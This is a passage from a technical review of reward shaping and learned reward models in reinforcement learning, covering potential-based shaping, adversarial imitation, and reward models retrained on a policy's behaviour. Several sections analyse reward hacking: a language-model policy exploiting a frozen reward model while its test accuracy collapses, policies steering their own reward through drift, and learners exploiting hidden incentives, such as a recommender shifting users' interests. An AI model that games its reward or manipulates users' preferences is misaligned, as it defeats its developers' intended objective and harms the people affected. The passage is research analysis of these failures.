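Fading out a shaping reward causes the same problem. Suppose an agent passes through three states with potentials 0, 10 and 0, and the designer halves the weight on the shaping reward between the two steps. The agent gains 10 on the first step and loses only 5 on the second, so it keeps 5 for visiting the middle state. Bahrpeyma notes that the weight has to be part of the potential, so that the agent loses the same weighted amount it gained.

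### Random potentials in a maze

Before 2012, some researchers believed that a policy couldn't settle until its shaping reward had settled. Devlin and Kudenko tested this with potentials that never settle. A Q-learning agent had to find the shortest route through a maze, which was 41 steps long. It received a reward of -1 for each step and 100 for reaching the goal. In one condition, every state the agent entered received a new random potential between 0 and 50. In another, the random potential ranged from 0 to the state's distance from the goal, which encouraged the agent to move away from the goal.

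In 100 repetitions of 1,000 episodes, agents in both conditions learned the 41-step route, as did agents without shaping. The shaped agents took longer, which is consistent with the guarantee because it covers only which policy is best, not how quickly the agent finds it. With potentials between 0 and 50, the added reward for a step has a standard deviation of about 20, while the penalty for a wasted step is only 1, so the agent needs many samples to tell good moves from bad ones.

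With several learners, the guarantee covers the game's Nash equilibria, which are combinations of policies that no single agent can improve on by changing only its own. Shaping leaves the set of equilibria unchanged but can change which one the agents reach. Devlin and Kudenko showed this with a game in which two agents can take a safe reward of 5 or try to coordinate, which earns 10 if they choose the same action and −10 if they don't. Without shaping, the agents learned to earn 10 in fewer than 10% of cases. Random shaping made this more common, and the agents never settled on the losing combination.

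Later researchers applied the same idea to curiosity bonuses, which don't normally have the potential-based form. Bahrpeyma describes a 2024 method by Forbes and colleagues that subtracts every bonus from the agent's reward by the end of the episode, adjusted for discounting. For example, with γ = 0.99, the method subtracts about 1.11 to cancel a bonus of 1 given ten steps earlier.

At least one attempt to make a changing bonus safe has failed. In 2015, Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed a method that turns any advice into a learned potential, and claimed that it left the best policy unchanged. Behboudian and colleagues later showed that the method could change the best policy, and that correcting it removed much of its benefit. The method's potentials depend on the action as well as the state, so the amount that shaping subtracts from an action's value can differ between actions. The proof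 for state potentials requires that amount to be the same for every action.

### Stored and recomputed rewards

When a learner reuses old experience from a replay buffer, engineers have to decide which version of the potentials to use. In the three-state example, the options give these results after the middle potential has risen from 2 to 5:

| Treatment of the two stored steps | First step | Second step | Sum |
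|---|---|---|---|
| Keep both rewards as recorded | 1 | −2 | −1 |
| Recompute every potential | 4 | −5 | −1 |
| Recompute only the potentials on arrival | 4 | −2 | 2 |
| Recompute only the second step | 1 | −5 | −4 |

The last two options break the cancellation, so they should never be used. The first two give the right sum for this episode, but each has a drawback when a learner combines steps from many episodes.

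Suppose the agent can reach the middle state through either of two corridors. It used the first early in training, when the middle state's potential was 2, and the second equally often later, when the potential was 5. If the buffer keeps the recorded rewards, the shaping reward for arriving is 2 through the first corridor and 5 through the second. But temporal-difference learning uses one value estimate for the middle state, which averages over all recorded departures, and their mean shaping reward is −3.5. The second corridor therefore looks 3 points better than the first, even though the shaping rewards in each recorded episode add up to the correct total.

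Recomputing every potential with the current network removes this bias, because both corridors then yield 5 and every departure yields −5. At any moment, the learner faces an ordinary shaping problem with fixed potentials. The best policy is the same in all of these problems, but the correct values differ. When the middle state's potential rises by 3, its correct shaped value falls by 3. Until the learner's estimate of that value catches up, it is too high by up to 3 points.

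Bahrpeyma found no controlled study of which option works better. One compromise is to change the potentials only at set intervals and clear or reweight the buffer each time, but this wastes some of the stored experience. Learners that train only on fresh data avoid the storage problem, but their value estimates must still adjust as the potentials change.

### Using the agent's own value estimate as the potential

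A good potential should be high in promising states, so the optimal value function V\* would be a natural choice if it were known. *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues, 2025) instead uses the agent's current estimate of V\*. The potential is ηV(s), where V(s) is the highest current action value in state s and η is a constant factor. The estimate therefore determines the shaping reward, which in turn trains the estimate.

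The resting point of the loop follows from a short derivation. Averaging over next states s′, a full update sets the value of action a in state s to

Q(s, a) ← r + γηV(s′) − ηV(s) + γV(s′)

At the resting point, both sides are equal. Taking the maximum over actions and moving ηV(s) to the left gives

(1 + η)V(s) = max [r + γ(1 + η)V(s′)]

This is the equation that defines the optimal value function, with (1 + η)V in place of V. Since V\* is its only solution, the estimate settles at

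V(s) = V\*(s)/(1 + η)

and the potential settles at ηV\*(s)/(1 + η). Each action's value ends up lower than its true optimal value by this same amount, so the best action doesn't change. If two actions are truly worth 10 and 9 and η is 2, the learner's values settle at about 3.33 and 2.33. The values are smaller, but the gap between the actions is still 1.

Adamczyk and colleagues prove that the loop reaches this point if each full update shrinks all errors, which is guaranteed when

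−1 < η < (1 − γ)/(1 + γ)

The upper limit is about 0.11 for γ = 0.8, 0.05 for γ = 0.9 and 0.005 for γ = 0.99. The proof therefore covers hardly any positive shaping at the discount factors common in deep learning.

There is a reason to expect larger factors to work when the learner takes small steps. For the simpler problem of estimating the value of a fixed policy, an update with step size α can be rearranged as

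V(s) ← V(s) + α(1 + η)[r/(1 + η) + γV(s′) − V(s)]

This is ordinary temporal-difference learning with the step size multiplied by 1 + η and the rewards divided by 1 + η. Adamczyk and colleagues also state this equivalence. A full update has α = 1, so any positive η makes the effective step size greater than 1 and can cause overshooting. Consider two states that always lead to each other, with γ = 0.9 and η = 0.1. Each full update multiplies an error in the difference between their values by −1.09, so the error grows. With α = 0.1, each update multiplies it by 0.79, so it shrinks toward zero.

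The tabular experiments also indicate that the limit is conservative. On a 7×7 grid with γ = 0.8, performance kept improving up to about three times the proven limit, where learning took roughly 20% fewer updates than without shaping.

Adamczyk and colleagues then added the method to a deep Q-network on 40 Atari games, with 10 million steps and five runs per setting. They tried six positive values of η and compared the best one for each game with the unshaped learner. Scores improved by more than 10% in 21 games and more than doubled in 5, while shaping hurt performance in 6. Choosing the best of six values for each game favours the shaped learner, since some values would score higher by chance. The median score rose from 45% to 60% of human level, and an η of about 2 worked best overall. That is about 400 times the proven limit for the discount factor of 0.99 used in these experiments. Negative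 values of η did worse than even the largest positive value, although the proof allows them.

### Why a lagged potential can be worse

Adamczyk and colleagues found, contrary to their expectations, that computing the potential from the learner's live network worked far better than using the target network. Bahrpeyma suggests the target network as a possible safeguard, since it changes less often.

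A small example suggests why. Suppose a single state gives a reward of 1 and then ends the episode, and η is 2. The end state has a potential of zero, so the training target for the state's value is 1 − 2V. If V comes from the live network and the steps are small, the estimate settles smoothly at 1/3. If V comes from a frozen copy and the learner fits each target completely before refreshing the copy, the estimate goes from 0 to 1, −1, 3 and −5, swinging more widely each time.

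Long copying periods can cause the same kind of overshooting in Q-learning. In the Atari experiments, the learner probably didn't fit each target completely, so the effect would have been milder. With a factor well below 1, the copy would also be stable in this example.

### What is unproved for deep networks

Devlin and Kudenko's theorem concerns which policies are best in the shaped problem. Bahrpeyma's review stresses that the theorem doesn't cover how a deep network learns from shaped rewards, and that the convergence proof for bootstrapped shaping covers only tabular learners. No general result describes when learning is stable for an agent that computes its shaping reward from its own estimates and uses a neural network, a target network and a replay buffer.

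As with curiosity bonuses, part of the difficulty is that the reward depends on network weights the learner can't observe. The added rewards still cancel over each episode, but the value function's target changes with the weights, and a value function that takes only the environment's state as input can't represent that dependence.

A shaping reward can leave the best policy unchanged and still make the learner less likely to find it. Adding the same constant to every potential shouldn't matter in the idealised setting, but Müller and Kudenko found in 2025 that it measurably changed how well shaping worked for deep learners. Bahrpeyma cites work by Gupta and colleagues that identifies settings where potential-based shaping substantially impairs performance.

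### Shaping a language model with frozen or live features

*Meta-Learned Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chu, 2026) compares frozen and live features. Its method, MeRLa, adds a learned shaping score to the output of an ordinary reward model. A small network computes this score from a language model's features for the prompt and the answer. Chu trains the network on 64 auxiliary tasks and freezes it before policy training. The features normally come from a frozen copy of the initial model, and the comparison replaces these with features from the policy itself as it trains.

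| Source of the features | Variance of the shaping score over 1,000 steps | Win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen copy | 0.002 | 90.8% |
| Live policy | 0.087 | 87.1% |

AlpacaEval 2.0 measures how often a judge model prefers the policy's answers to a reference model's, with a correction for length. Win rates varied by only about half a point across repeated runs with frozen features, so the 3.7-point gap is probably not noise. The same training method reached 84.3% without any shaping score, so shaping from live features still helped, but less than half as much as shaping from frozen features. The comparison uses only one model, with 8 billion parameters.

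The variances are harder to interpret. With a frozen reader and a frozen readout, the variance for a fixed answer should be zero. The reported 0.002 suggests that the answers changed during training, in which case the 0.087 mixes changes in behaviour with reward drift. Scoring a fixed set of answers at every checkpoint would separate the two. The policy trained with GRPO, which cancels any drift that affects all answers to a prompt equally, and the variance doesn't show how much of the drift was cancelled.

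Chu also gives a simple bound on the drift. If the readout is Lipschitz with constant L, the score of a fixed answer can change by at most L times the distance that its features have moved:

|Φ(hₜ) − Φ(h₀)| ≤ L‖hₜ − h₀‖

Here h₀ and hₜ are the answer's features at the start and at step t. If L = 2 and the features have moved by 0.05, the score can change by at most 0.1. Two answers are then certain to keep their order only if their scores originally differed by more than 0.2, because one could rise while the other falls. Chu limits L by restricting how much each layer of the readout can stretch its input, but this doesn't limit how far the features move, so the bound still grows as they move further from h₀.

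### Does MeRLa leave the best answer unchanged?

Chu claims that the shaping score preserves the optimal policy because it has a potential-based form. The paper gives a potential φ to every partial answer and writes the score of a whole answer as a sum over its tokens, the pieces of text that the model produces one at a time. Without discounting, this sum telescopes to

Φ(x, y) = φ(x, y) − φ(x, empty answer)

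The second term is the same for every answer to a prompt, but the first is the potential of the finished answer, which depends on the policy. The finished answer is the last state, so Chu is wrong to conclude that the sum is independent of the policy because it depends only on the first and last states. This is the same mistake as giving the two maze exits different potentials.

A difference between final potentials can therefore change which answer is best. Suppose the reward model scores two answers 1.0 and 0.9, and their final potentials are 0 and 0.5. MeRLa multiplies the shaping score by 0.3. Without the term that both answers share, the totals are 1.0 and 1.05, so the second answer now scores higher.

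Any score for whole answers fits Chu's form, because one can give every unfinished answer a potential of zero and every finished answer a potential equal to its score. Chu trains the shaping network to stay close to this form and reports a remaining error of only 0.0034, but staying close to it doesn't protect the ranking of answers. With a discount factor below 1, the potentials of partial answers also no longer cancel completely, because Chu's formula doesn't discount later tokens' terms. The remainder can depend on the length of the answer.

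Shaping preserves the ranking only if the final potential is zero or the same for every answer to a given prompt. Without discounting, every answer to a prompt then gets the same total shaping score. If this score is applied as a single number per answer, it has no effect on GRPO, which removes it by subtracting the group's mean. MeRLa's gain of 6.5 points over plain GRPO must therefore come from changing the relative rewards of the answers. This may well be an improvement, since the original reward model is imperfect, but it means the policy is training on a different objective.

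Shaping with a final potential of zero can still help a learner that uses a separate reward for each token, because the shaping can show which parts of an answer were promising. Bahrpeyma's review includes a 2024 method by Chan and colleagues that spreads an answer's final score over its tokens and provably preserves the best policy. Live features would also be less risky in such a scheme. If the same version of the network scores every token of an answer, any potential the policy gains along the way is lost by the end. Drift could then change the rewards of individual tokens between training steps, but not the ranking of finished answers.

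## What happens when the reward model is retrained on the policy's behaviour?

In many systems a learned model supplies the entire reward, rather than a shaping score that supplements another reward, and engineers keep retraining it on the policy's behaviour. How well this works depends largely on whether they retrain it against expert demonstrations, an outside measure of success, or its own scores.

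### Adversarial imitation

The discriminator in adversarial imitation, D, estimates the probability that a state and action came from an expert's demonstrations. The policy learns from a reward such as

r = −log(1 − D)

If the expert takes an action with frequency e and the policy takes it with frequency p, the best possible discriminator outputs e/(e + p), so the action's reward is log(1 + e/p). For example, if the expert chooses evenly between two actions but the policy picks the first only 20% of the time, the first action's reward is 1.25 and the second's is 0.49, so the policy shifts towards the first. Once the policy also chooses evenly, both rewards are log 2, or about 0.69.

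Once the policy matches the expert, the best discriminator outputs 1/2 everywhere, so every action gets the same reward. This is a sign of success, but it makes the final reward useless for training a new policy, because the reward no longer distinguishes good behaviour from bad. If the constant reward is positive, such as 0.69 per step, a policy can also get more total reward by making its episodes longer, at least until the discriminator learns to detect the extra steps.

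*C-GAIL* (Luo, Pearce and colleagues, 2024) shows that the standard method doesn't settle at this match because it includes an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for acting unpredictably. When the discriminator outputs 1/2 everywhere, only this bonus differs between policies, so the policy becomes more random than the expert. For example, if an expert takes one of two actions 90% of the time and the bonus has a weight of 0.1, the loop settles with the policy taking that action about 86% of the time. Removing the bonus would fix this, though more data or a larger network wouldn't. Luo and colleagues keep the bonus because it encourages exploration and reduces overfitting.

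The loop can also oscillate. If the policy overuses an action, the discriminator lowers that action's score. The score is still low when the policy gets back down to the expert's frequency, so the policy overshoots. Luo and colleagues write down simplified equations for episodes with a single decision. For an expert who chooses evenly among n actions in a single state, with no entropy bonus, small deviations from the match grow or shrink like e^(st), where

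s² + (8/n)s + 4 = 0

Deviations die out without oscillating when there are two actions, but with 100 actions they oscillate, and each cycle is only about 12% smaller than the last. The term 8/n returns each score to its correct value, and its effect is weak for rare actions because the discriminator sees few examples of them. If training takes discrete steps, the oscillations grow whenever the step size exceeds 2/n, which is 0.02 for 100 actions.

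*C-GAIL* addresses this with a penalty that pulls the discriminator's output towards 1/2. In the equation above, a pull of strength k changes 8/n to 8/n + k. With 100 actions and k = 1, the largest stable step rises from 0.02 to 0.27, and each cycle is about 83% smaller than the last. The pull is zero at 1/2, so it doesn't move the point where the policy matches the expert. The stability proof covers only the single-decision setting and starting points near that match, and it assumes an added correction to the policy's update that requires the expert's action probabilities. On five simulated robot tasks, the penalty sped up learning, reduced the oscillations and brought the policy closer to the expert.

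### Two moving parts in the value target

More efficient versions of adversarial imitation reuse old experience and train a critic on targets of the form

rₜ(s, a) + γQ̄(s′, a′)

where Q̄ is a target network. The target network slows changes in the second term, but the discriminator's updates still change the first. Blondé and colleagues describe this as an extra moving part in a target that is already hard to learn from. Their learner recomputes each reward with the latest discriminator when it draws a stored step. But the discriminator has learned to separate the expert from a mixture of past policies, so it may judge the current policy by contrast with behaviour that the policy has since abandoned.

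Errors in the reward also accumulate in the value estimate. If the discriminator's errors make every reward too high by 0.05, the value estimate is too high by 5 when the discount factor is 0.99.

Overfitting makes these errors worse. The experiments used ten demonstrations with about 50 recorded steps each, so the discriminator could memorise the roughly 500 expert examples. The resulting reward has narrow peaks at those examples. The critic learns these peaks through temporal-difference learning, and the policy then optimises for them.

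#### Limiting how sharply the reward can change

Blondé and colleagues counter this by making the discriminator approximately Lipschitz, so that a small change in the state or action can change its output by only a limited amount. They add a gradient penalty to its loss:

λ(‖∇D‖ − k)²

The gradient is with respect to the state and action, k is the target steepness and λ is the penalty's weight. A one-sided version that penalises only gradients above k worked about as well, which suggests that the upper limit is what matters.

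Without the gradient penalty, the off-policy learner earned almost no reward on the simulated robot tasks. Normalising the discriminator's weights helped slightly, and randomising the labels of expert examples as well helped considerably, but the policies remained far below the expert. With the penalty, they came close to the expert's performance. An on-policy version, which learned only from fresh data, reached peak performance without the penalty, and did so sooner on two of five tasks. Blondé and colleagues attribute the difference to the off-policy critic learning from its own estimates. But the two versions also give the discriminator different data, so this comparison doesn't isolate the cause.

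The exact form of regularisation may matter less than these results suggest. Blondé and colleagues discuss a later study of more than 500,000 trained agents, in which methods that enforce the Lipschitz condition were always among the best, but ordinary techniques such as dropout and weight decay often matched them.

A short calculation shows why a steep reward is a problem for the critic. Suppose a small change in the state and action changes the immediate reward by at most δ times its size, and each further step stretches the change by at most a factor L. The reward k steps later then changes by at most δLᵏ times the original change. Adding up the discounted terms limits the steepness of the value function to

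δ/(1 − γL)

as long as γL is below 1. With γ = 0.99 and L = 1, the value function can be 100 times as steep as the reward. With L = 1.02, the formula gives no limit at all.

*Lipschitzness Is All You Need* states a tighter limit, which would be about 7δ instead of 100δ when L is 1. But its proof wrongly assumes that the squared length of a sum of vectors can't exceed the sum of their squared lengths. A state that never changes is a counterexample. If the reward is δ times the state, every future reward shifts by the same amount, and the discounted effects add up to 100δ. The paper is still right that a steep reward can produce a much steeper value function.

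The reward's stability also depends on the formula that computes it from the discriminator's output, D. When D is 0.01, as it might be for a poor policy early in training, a small change in D changes −log(1 − D) by about the same amount, but changes log D by about 100 times as much. A limit on the discriminator therefore stabilises the first reward much better than the second.

The Lipschitz condition limits how sharply the reward varies between behaviours at any one point in training. It doesn't limit how much the reward for a fixed behaviour changes from one discriminator update to the next, so it makes the critic's task easier without preventing reward drift.

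#### Normalised and frozen rewards

Blondé and colleagues found that normalisation did not help when the scale of the rewards kept changing. They tested normalised returns and Pop-Art, a method for learning values whose scale varies, and both did significantly worse on the Hopper and Walker2d tasks. They attribute this to the running averages used for normalisation, which include rewards from outdated discriminators and slow the critic when it needs to adapt quickly.

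Another experiment used a frozen reward based on random expert distillation. This method trains the predictor from random network distillation on the expert's data alone, then rewards the policy wherever the prediction error is low. On every task, the policy stopped improving well below the expert's level. Once it was roughly similar to the expert, nearly all its rewards were the same, so it could gain little reward by doing more than staying upright until the time limit. The discriminator kept learning, so it could keep detecting new differences between the policy and the expert. The two rewards also measure different things, so freezing may not be the only reason the frozen reward did worse.

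### Inverse reinforcement learning

Inverse reinforcement learning tries to recover a reward that explains the expert's behaviour and remains useful after training. Zeng, Garcia and colleagues (2022), in *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees*, look for the reward whose best policy, with an entropy bonus, makes the expert's actions most likely. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, each update changes the weights by

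step size × (expert's average features − policy's average features)

If the expert's average for a feature is 0.8, the policy's is 0.5 and the step size is 0.1, the feature's weight rises by 0.03. As in adversarial imitation, the updates stop when the averages match, but here the reward doesn't become constant. For a single decision with an entropy weight of 1, the best policy chooses each action with probability proportional to e^r, where r is the action's reward. If the expert takes one of two actions 90% of the time, the policy matches the expert only when the two rewards differ by log 9, or about 2.2. The entropy bonus keeps this reward informative, although in adversarial imitation it pushes the policy away from the expert.

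Older methods trained the policy to completion after every change in the reward. Zeng and colleagues instead alternate single updates of the policy and the reward. This takes less computation, but an unfinished policy can send the reward in the wrong direction. *Structural Estimation of Markov Decision Processes in High-Dimensional State Space* (2022) also points out this difficulty. Zeng and colleagues address it by making the policy learn faster than the reward. Under a fixed reward, the policy's error shrinks by a constant factor per update, while the reward takes steps proportional to 1/√K in a run of K updates. They prove that the average error of the policy and the average squared gradient of the reward's objective both shrink in proportion to 1/√K, so a run 100 times longer reduces these bounds tenfold.

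The proof assumes that, under every policy, the starting state soon stops affecting the distribution of later states, and that the reward's gradient with respect to its parameters is bounded and changes smoothly. It allows the policy to generate the training data, but requires exact action values. The method finds the best solution when the reward is linear in fixed features, but guarantees only a point with a small gradient when the reward is a neural network. *Convergence of a model-free entropy-regularized inverse reinforcement learning algorithm* (2024) also updates the policy and reward in a single loop, and needs neither exact action values nor infinitely long trajectories.

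Zeng and colleagues tested whether the learned reward was useful on its own by training it on a simulated four-legged robot and then using it to train a new policy for a disabled version of the robot. The new policy scored 188, compared with 130 for a policy trained on a reward from an adversarial method and 320 for one trained on the true reward. The learned reward had therefore kept much of its information, but it still performed much worse than the true reward.

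### A fast reward with a slow copy

The opposite order of learning speeds can also work. Qian, Weng and Tan (2023), in *Learning Rewards to Optimize Global Performance Metrics in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, start from a measure of overall performance, such as a driving score that combines safety, time and distance. They train a network to assign rewards to individual steps so that a learned function of the total reward matches the measured score. They then train the policy on these rewards and repeat the process with its new behaviour.

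One method requires the reward's learning rate to be at least as high as the critic's, and the critic's to be at least as high as the policy's. It also uses a target reward network, which is a copy of the reward network refreshed at regular intervals. The policy trains on a weighted sum of the rewards from the current network and the copy.

The reward can learn quickly and still be delayed, because the learning rate controls how well it fits the latest data, while the copy controls when the policy receives the result. Suppose the policy receives rewards only from the copy, which engineers refresh every 500 reward updates. If the reward network removes 1% of its remaining error per update, less than 1% of the error is left at the next refresh, so the policy gets a steady reward between refreshes and nearly the full correction at each one. A network that removes only 0.1% per update still has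 61% of its error at that point, so the policy gets a delayed reward that is still mostly uncorrected.

The refreshes still have to come before the policy has changed much. If the policy adapts fully to each copy, it is in practice the faster learner, which can destabilise a policy that runs away under a fixed reward.

Learning rates alone don't determine whether the policy or the reward model changes faster. In the algorithm of Qian and colleagues, the policy trains for many steps between rounds of reward training. A reward model with three times the policy's learning rate but a tenth as many updates will probably change more slowly than the policy overall.

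On a driving simulator, the full method scored higher than policies trained with the reward functions used by the winner and runner-up of a 2020 competition. Removing the target reward network lowered the score and made it more variable. Qian and colleagues take the order of the learning rates from actor-critic theory, and the main ablation study didn't test it.

Their order is the reverse of Zeng and colleagues', but each suits its problem. Zeng and colleagues can safely let the policy learn faster than the reward because, with an entropy bonus, the policy has a single best response to any fixed reward. In the reversed order, the reward can learn faster because it must match a measured score, which gives it a definite target for any fixed policy.

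### Retraining a language model's reward on checked answers

*Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) directly tests whether retraining helps when a language model is trained on mathematics problems. It compares a frozen reward model with one retrained at every step. The reward model uses each problem's reference answer to score the policy's solution.

Hong and colleagues retrain the reward model on pairs of correct and incorrect solutions. A rule-based checker picks the correct solution from the policy's own attempts. 96% of the answers it accepts are correct, but so are about 28% of the answers it rejects. Hong and colleagues therefore have a second language model rewrite the correct solution to reach a wrong answer, rather than using rejected answers as the incorrect examples. The checker then confirms the change.

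| Reward | Average accuracy, Qwen2.5-1.5B | Average accuracy, Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 54.9% | 38.5% |
| Rule-based checker | 57.5% | 42.2% |
| Frozen reward model | 38.9% | 24.8% |
| Retrained reward model | 58.0% | 42.7% |

With a frozen reward model, the Qwen policy's training reward rose to nearly 1 after about 120 steps while its accuracy on test problems collapsed. With retraining, the reward stayed around 0.5 and accuracy kept improving. Retraining prevented this collapse, but it outperformed the checker alone by only about half a point.

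The reward model's accuracy on a separate benchmark was 89.4% before the policy's training and stayed around 89.7% throughout retraining. Two reward models with almost the same benchmark accuracy therefore led to very different policies. The benchmark measures how well a reward model judges typical answers, but training pushes the policy towards unusual answers that the reward model misjudges.

Hong and colleagues argue that retraining closes these loopholes as the policy finds them. This is plausible, but the incorrect examples are altered versions of correct solutions, not the answers that fooled the reward model. Alternatively, the reward may change too often for the policy to perfect any one exploit. Retraining on a fixed set of older answers would help distinguish the two explanations.

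### A reward model that reads the policy's features

Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, go further by feeding the policy's own features into the reward model. Their method, R2M, takes the features from the policy's last layer for every token of the prompt and answer. An attention module selects information from these features and combines it with the reward model's summary of the text. The policy's features start with zero weight and gain weight during training. After each policy update, R2M retrains the attention module and the final scoring layer and keeps the rest of the reward model frozen.

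Besides the usual argument against frozen reward models, another reason for this design is that the policy's features contain useful information about quality. Huang and colleagues found that pairs of answers with different human preference labels had less similar features than pairs with the same label, especially in the deeper layers. They also prove an upper limit on the reward model's error that is lower with R2M. The limit has two terms, but the one that grows as the policy's answers shift is the same with and without R2M, so the proof doesn't show that tracking the policy reduces the harm from the shift.

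The experiments are more persuasive. The table shows length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2 for Llama-3-8B, trained with a method that compares each answer's reward with the average reward of the other answers in its group.

| Reward model | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Frozen, without policy features | 28.4% |
| Scoring layer retrained, without policy features | 31.0% |
| Policy features added, no retraining | 24.4% |
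| Random noise in place of policy features | 25.4% |
| Full R2M | 34.5% |

The full method also produced slightly shorter answers than training with the frozen reward model did, so longer answers don't explain the gain. On a summarisation task, it raised the win rate from 75.3% to 81.6%.

The noise result shows that the policy's features contain useful information, but it doesn't show that the features have to come from the current policy. Testing that would require the same attention module to read features from a frozen copy of the initial policy. In Chu's experiment with a learned shaping score, frozen features worked better than live ones, but the scoring network was also frozen, so it couldn't adapt as the live features changed.

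#### The risk of dependence

R2M uses no new human labels. For each prompt, it takes the answers that the reward model scored highest and lowest, treats them as the better and the worse, and trains the reward model to widen the gap. This strengthens the reward model's judgement whether or not it is correct. For example, if a bad answer scores 0.52 and a good one 0.48, the update raises the bad answer's score relative to the good one's, and nothing in the loss can reverse the order.

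A second loss term trains the model to separate the scores within each group more sharply. Huang and colleagues argue that this is safe because random errors between equally good answers cancel on average. But a reward model's errors are often systematic, such as a preference for longer answers, and systematic errors don't cancel. The term also divides the scores by their standard deviation, which magnifies small differences when the scores are nearly tied, as in GRPO.

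The reward also depends on the policy's features, so every policy update can make it drift even if the reward model's own parameters haven't changed. Huang and colleagues report that R2M gives higher rewards than the frozen model and take this as a sign of a better signal, but part of the difference could come from the drift.

So far, the feared decline hasn't appeared. On preference pairs with known labels, the reward model was 72.3% accurate without policy features. Accuracy fell to about 69% when Huang and colleagues first added them, then rose to 77.4% or 78.6% after training, depending on the policy. The model's own rankings were evidently good enough to learn from. But *Cooper* shows that a reward model can score well on benchmarks and still have flaws that a policy exploits, and the win rates cover only the training lengths that Huang and colleagues tried.

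## When can a policy steer its own reward?

Every policy update can make R2M's reward drift. Whether training also pushes the policy towards changes that raise its reward depends on which effects the algorithm accounts for when it updates the policy.

### The gradient when the policy and the reward share parameters

Let θ be the policy's parameters, and suppose the reward depends on them too. For a prompt x, the expected reward is a sum over all possible answers y:

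J(θ) = Σ π_θ(y|x) r_θ(x, y)

Both factors contain θ, so the product rule gives two sums:

∇J = Σ r_θ(x, y) ∇π_θ(y|x) + Σ π_θ(y|x) ∇r_θ(x, y)

Since ∇π equals π∇log π, each sum is an average over the answers that the policy samples:

∇J = E[r_θ(x, y) ∇log π_θ(y|x)] + E[∇r_θ(x, y)]

The sampling term, on the left, makes highly rewarded answers more likely. The score term, on the right, raises the scores of answers the policy already gives. An attached score keeps both terms, and a detached score keeps only the sampling term.

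Suppose a model gives answers A and B equally often, and they score 0.6 and 0.4. Raising a "choice" parameter by 1 raises the log-odds of A by 1 and both scores by 0.1. Raising a "score" parameter by 1 raises both scores by 1 and doesn't affect the answers. With a step size of 0.1, one attached update, which differentiates through the scores, raises the average score by about 0.1. Nearly all of that is drift, meaning a change in the scores themselves rather than in how often the model gives each answer. A detached update treats the scores as constants, so it doesn't change the score parameter, and the drift is about 200 times smaller. Some drift remains because the update still changes the choice parameter, which raises both scores. This drift is 0.0005, twice the gain from giving A more often.

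In general, if p is the sampling term, s is the score term and η is the step size, one small update adds this much drift to the average reward:

Detached: η(p · s)

Attached: η(p · s + ‖s‖²)

The extra part of the attached expression is never negative, so attaching the score always adds upward pressure on the scores. With a detached score, the scores can drift up or down, depending on whether the changes that favour good answers happen to raise or lower them. Fel and colleagues add that a policy can learn to evade a reader whether the score is attached or detached.

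GRPO's normalisation cancels only the drift that all answers in a group share. If the gradient flows through the normalised advantages, the score term vanishes on the first update after sampling, because the advantages in a group add up to zero. The term remains if the loss also includes the raw score as a penalty or bonus.

### Influence through the training data

If the reader is a separate network, the policy influences it more slowly, through the behaviour that engineers use to retrain it.

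Let φ be the reader's parameters, and φ(θ) the parameters that retraining produces from the behaviour of policy θ. The full effect of a policy change on the later reward is

dJ/dθ = sampling term + (∂J/∂φ)(dφ/dθ)

The product on the right measures how strongly the reward depends on the reader and how strongly the reader depends on the policy's behaviour. Ordinary policy-gradient methods omit this product. They score a batch of behaviour with the current reader and update the policy from those scores, treating the reader as fixed. The policy still affects its future reward by changing the reader, but the update doesn't favour actions because of that effect.

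An algorithm can credit an action for changing the reward if the return it assigns to that action includes rewards computed after the change. If the reader stays fixed until each episode ends, and the return ends there too, the return includes no such rewards. In a task without episodes, the discount factor determines how much later rewards count. A reward 1,000 steps away has a weight of about 0.004% with a discount factor of 0.99, but 37% with a factor of 0.999.

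### Hidden incentives

A short horizon doesn't always prevent a learner from exploiting its influence over the data it will later receive. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies learners that can improve their results this way. The paper calls an incentive "present" if a behaviour would improve performance, "revealed" if the learner would acquire that behaviour given enough capacity and training, and "hidden" if it is present but not revealed.

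Krueger and colleagues test this with a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous action. Cooperating lowers the current reward by 0.5 and raises the next one by 1, so it increases the discounted return whenever the discount factor is above 0.5. An agent that always cooperates earns 0 per step, while one that always defects earns −0.5. Krueger and colleagues set the discount factor to zero. An agent that optimises only its immediate reward should then defect, and cooperation indicates that training has revealed the hidden incentive.

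With a simple policy-gradient method, agents almost always defected. Many cooperated when Krueger and colleagues added population-based training, which trains several learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. Each learner still optimized only its immediate reward, but those that happened to cooperate received more reward and were more likely to be copied. Large populations and frequent selection made cooperation more common.

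A prediction task gave similar results. The correct prediction for each of two random targets was zero, but predicting more than 0.5 for one of them removed the randomness from the other at the next step. If that randomness has a variance of 1, a prediction just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the current squared error and reduces the next step's error by 1. Ordinary gradient descent did not learn to make this trade, while population-based training often did.

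Selection can favour agents that influence their own later rewards, even when it is based on reward from only one step. An agent that cooperates now probably cooperated on the previous step, so its current reward tends to be high. Q-learning with a discount factor of zero can mistakenly favour cooperation in the same way, without any selection between learners, because the agent mostly observes defection after defection, which earns −0.5, and cooperation after cooperation, which earns 0. In three of five runs, the agent kept cooperating 80–90% of the time.

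These tests involve a changing environment rather than a learned reward, but engineers can create a similar problem when they choose between training runs. Suppose two runs start with a measured reward of 0.40. One reaches 0.60 through better behaviour, and the other reaches 0.70, of which 0.20 is drift. An engineer who picks the run with the higher final reward gets the worse behaviour, even if neither run's gradient encouraged drift.

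Krueger and colleagues tried to remove the incentive by rotating learners between copies of the environment, so that the benefit of one learner's action went to the next. This reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly its original level in most of the small tests, but with ten learners and selection at every step, agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time. Rotation didn't work in a simulated news recommender, where showing an article increased a user's interest in the topic and could drive other users away. Population-based training improved the recommender's predictions but also changed users' interests faster and further. The extra change appeared only in recommenders with more than 60% accuracy, which suggests that weaker learners couldn't exploit their influence on users.

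### The stable policy and the optimal policy

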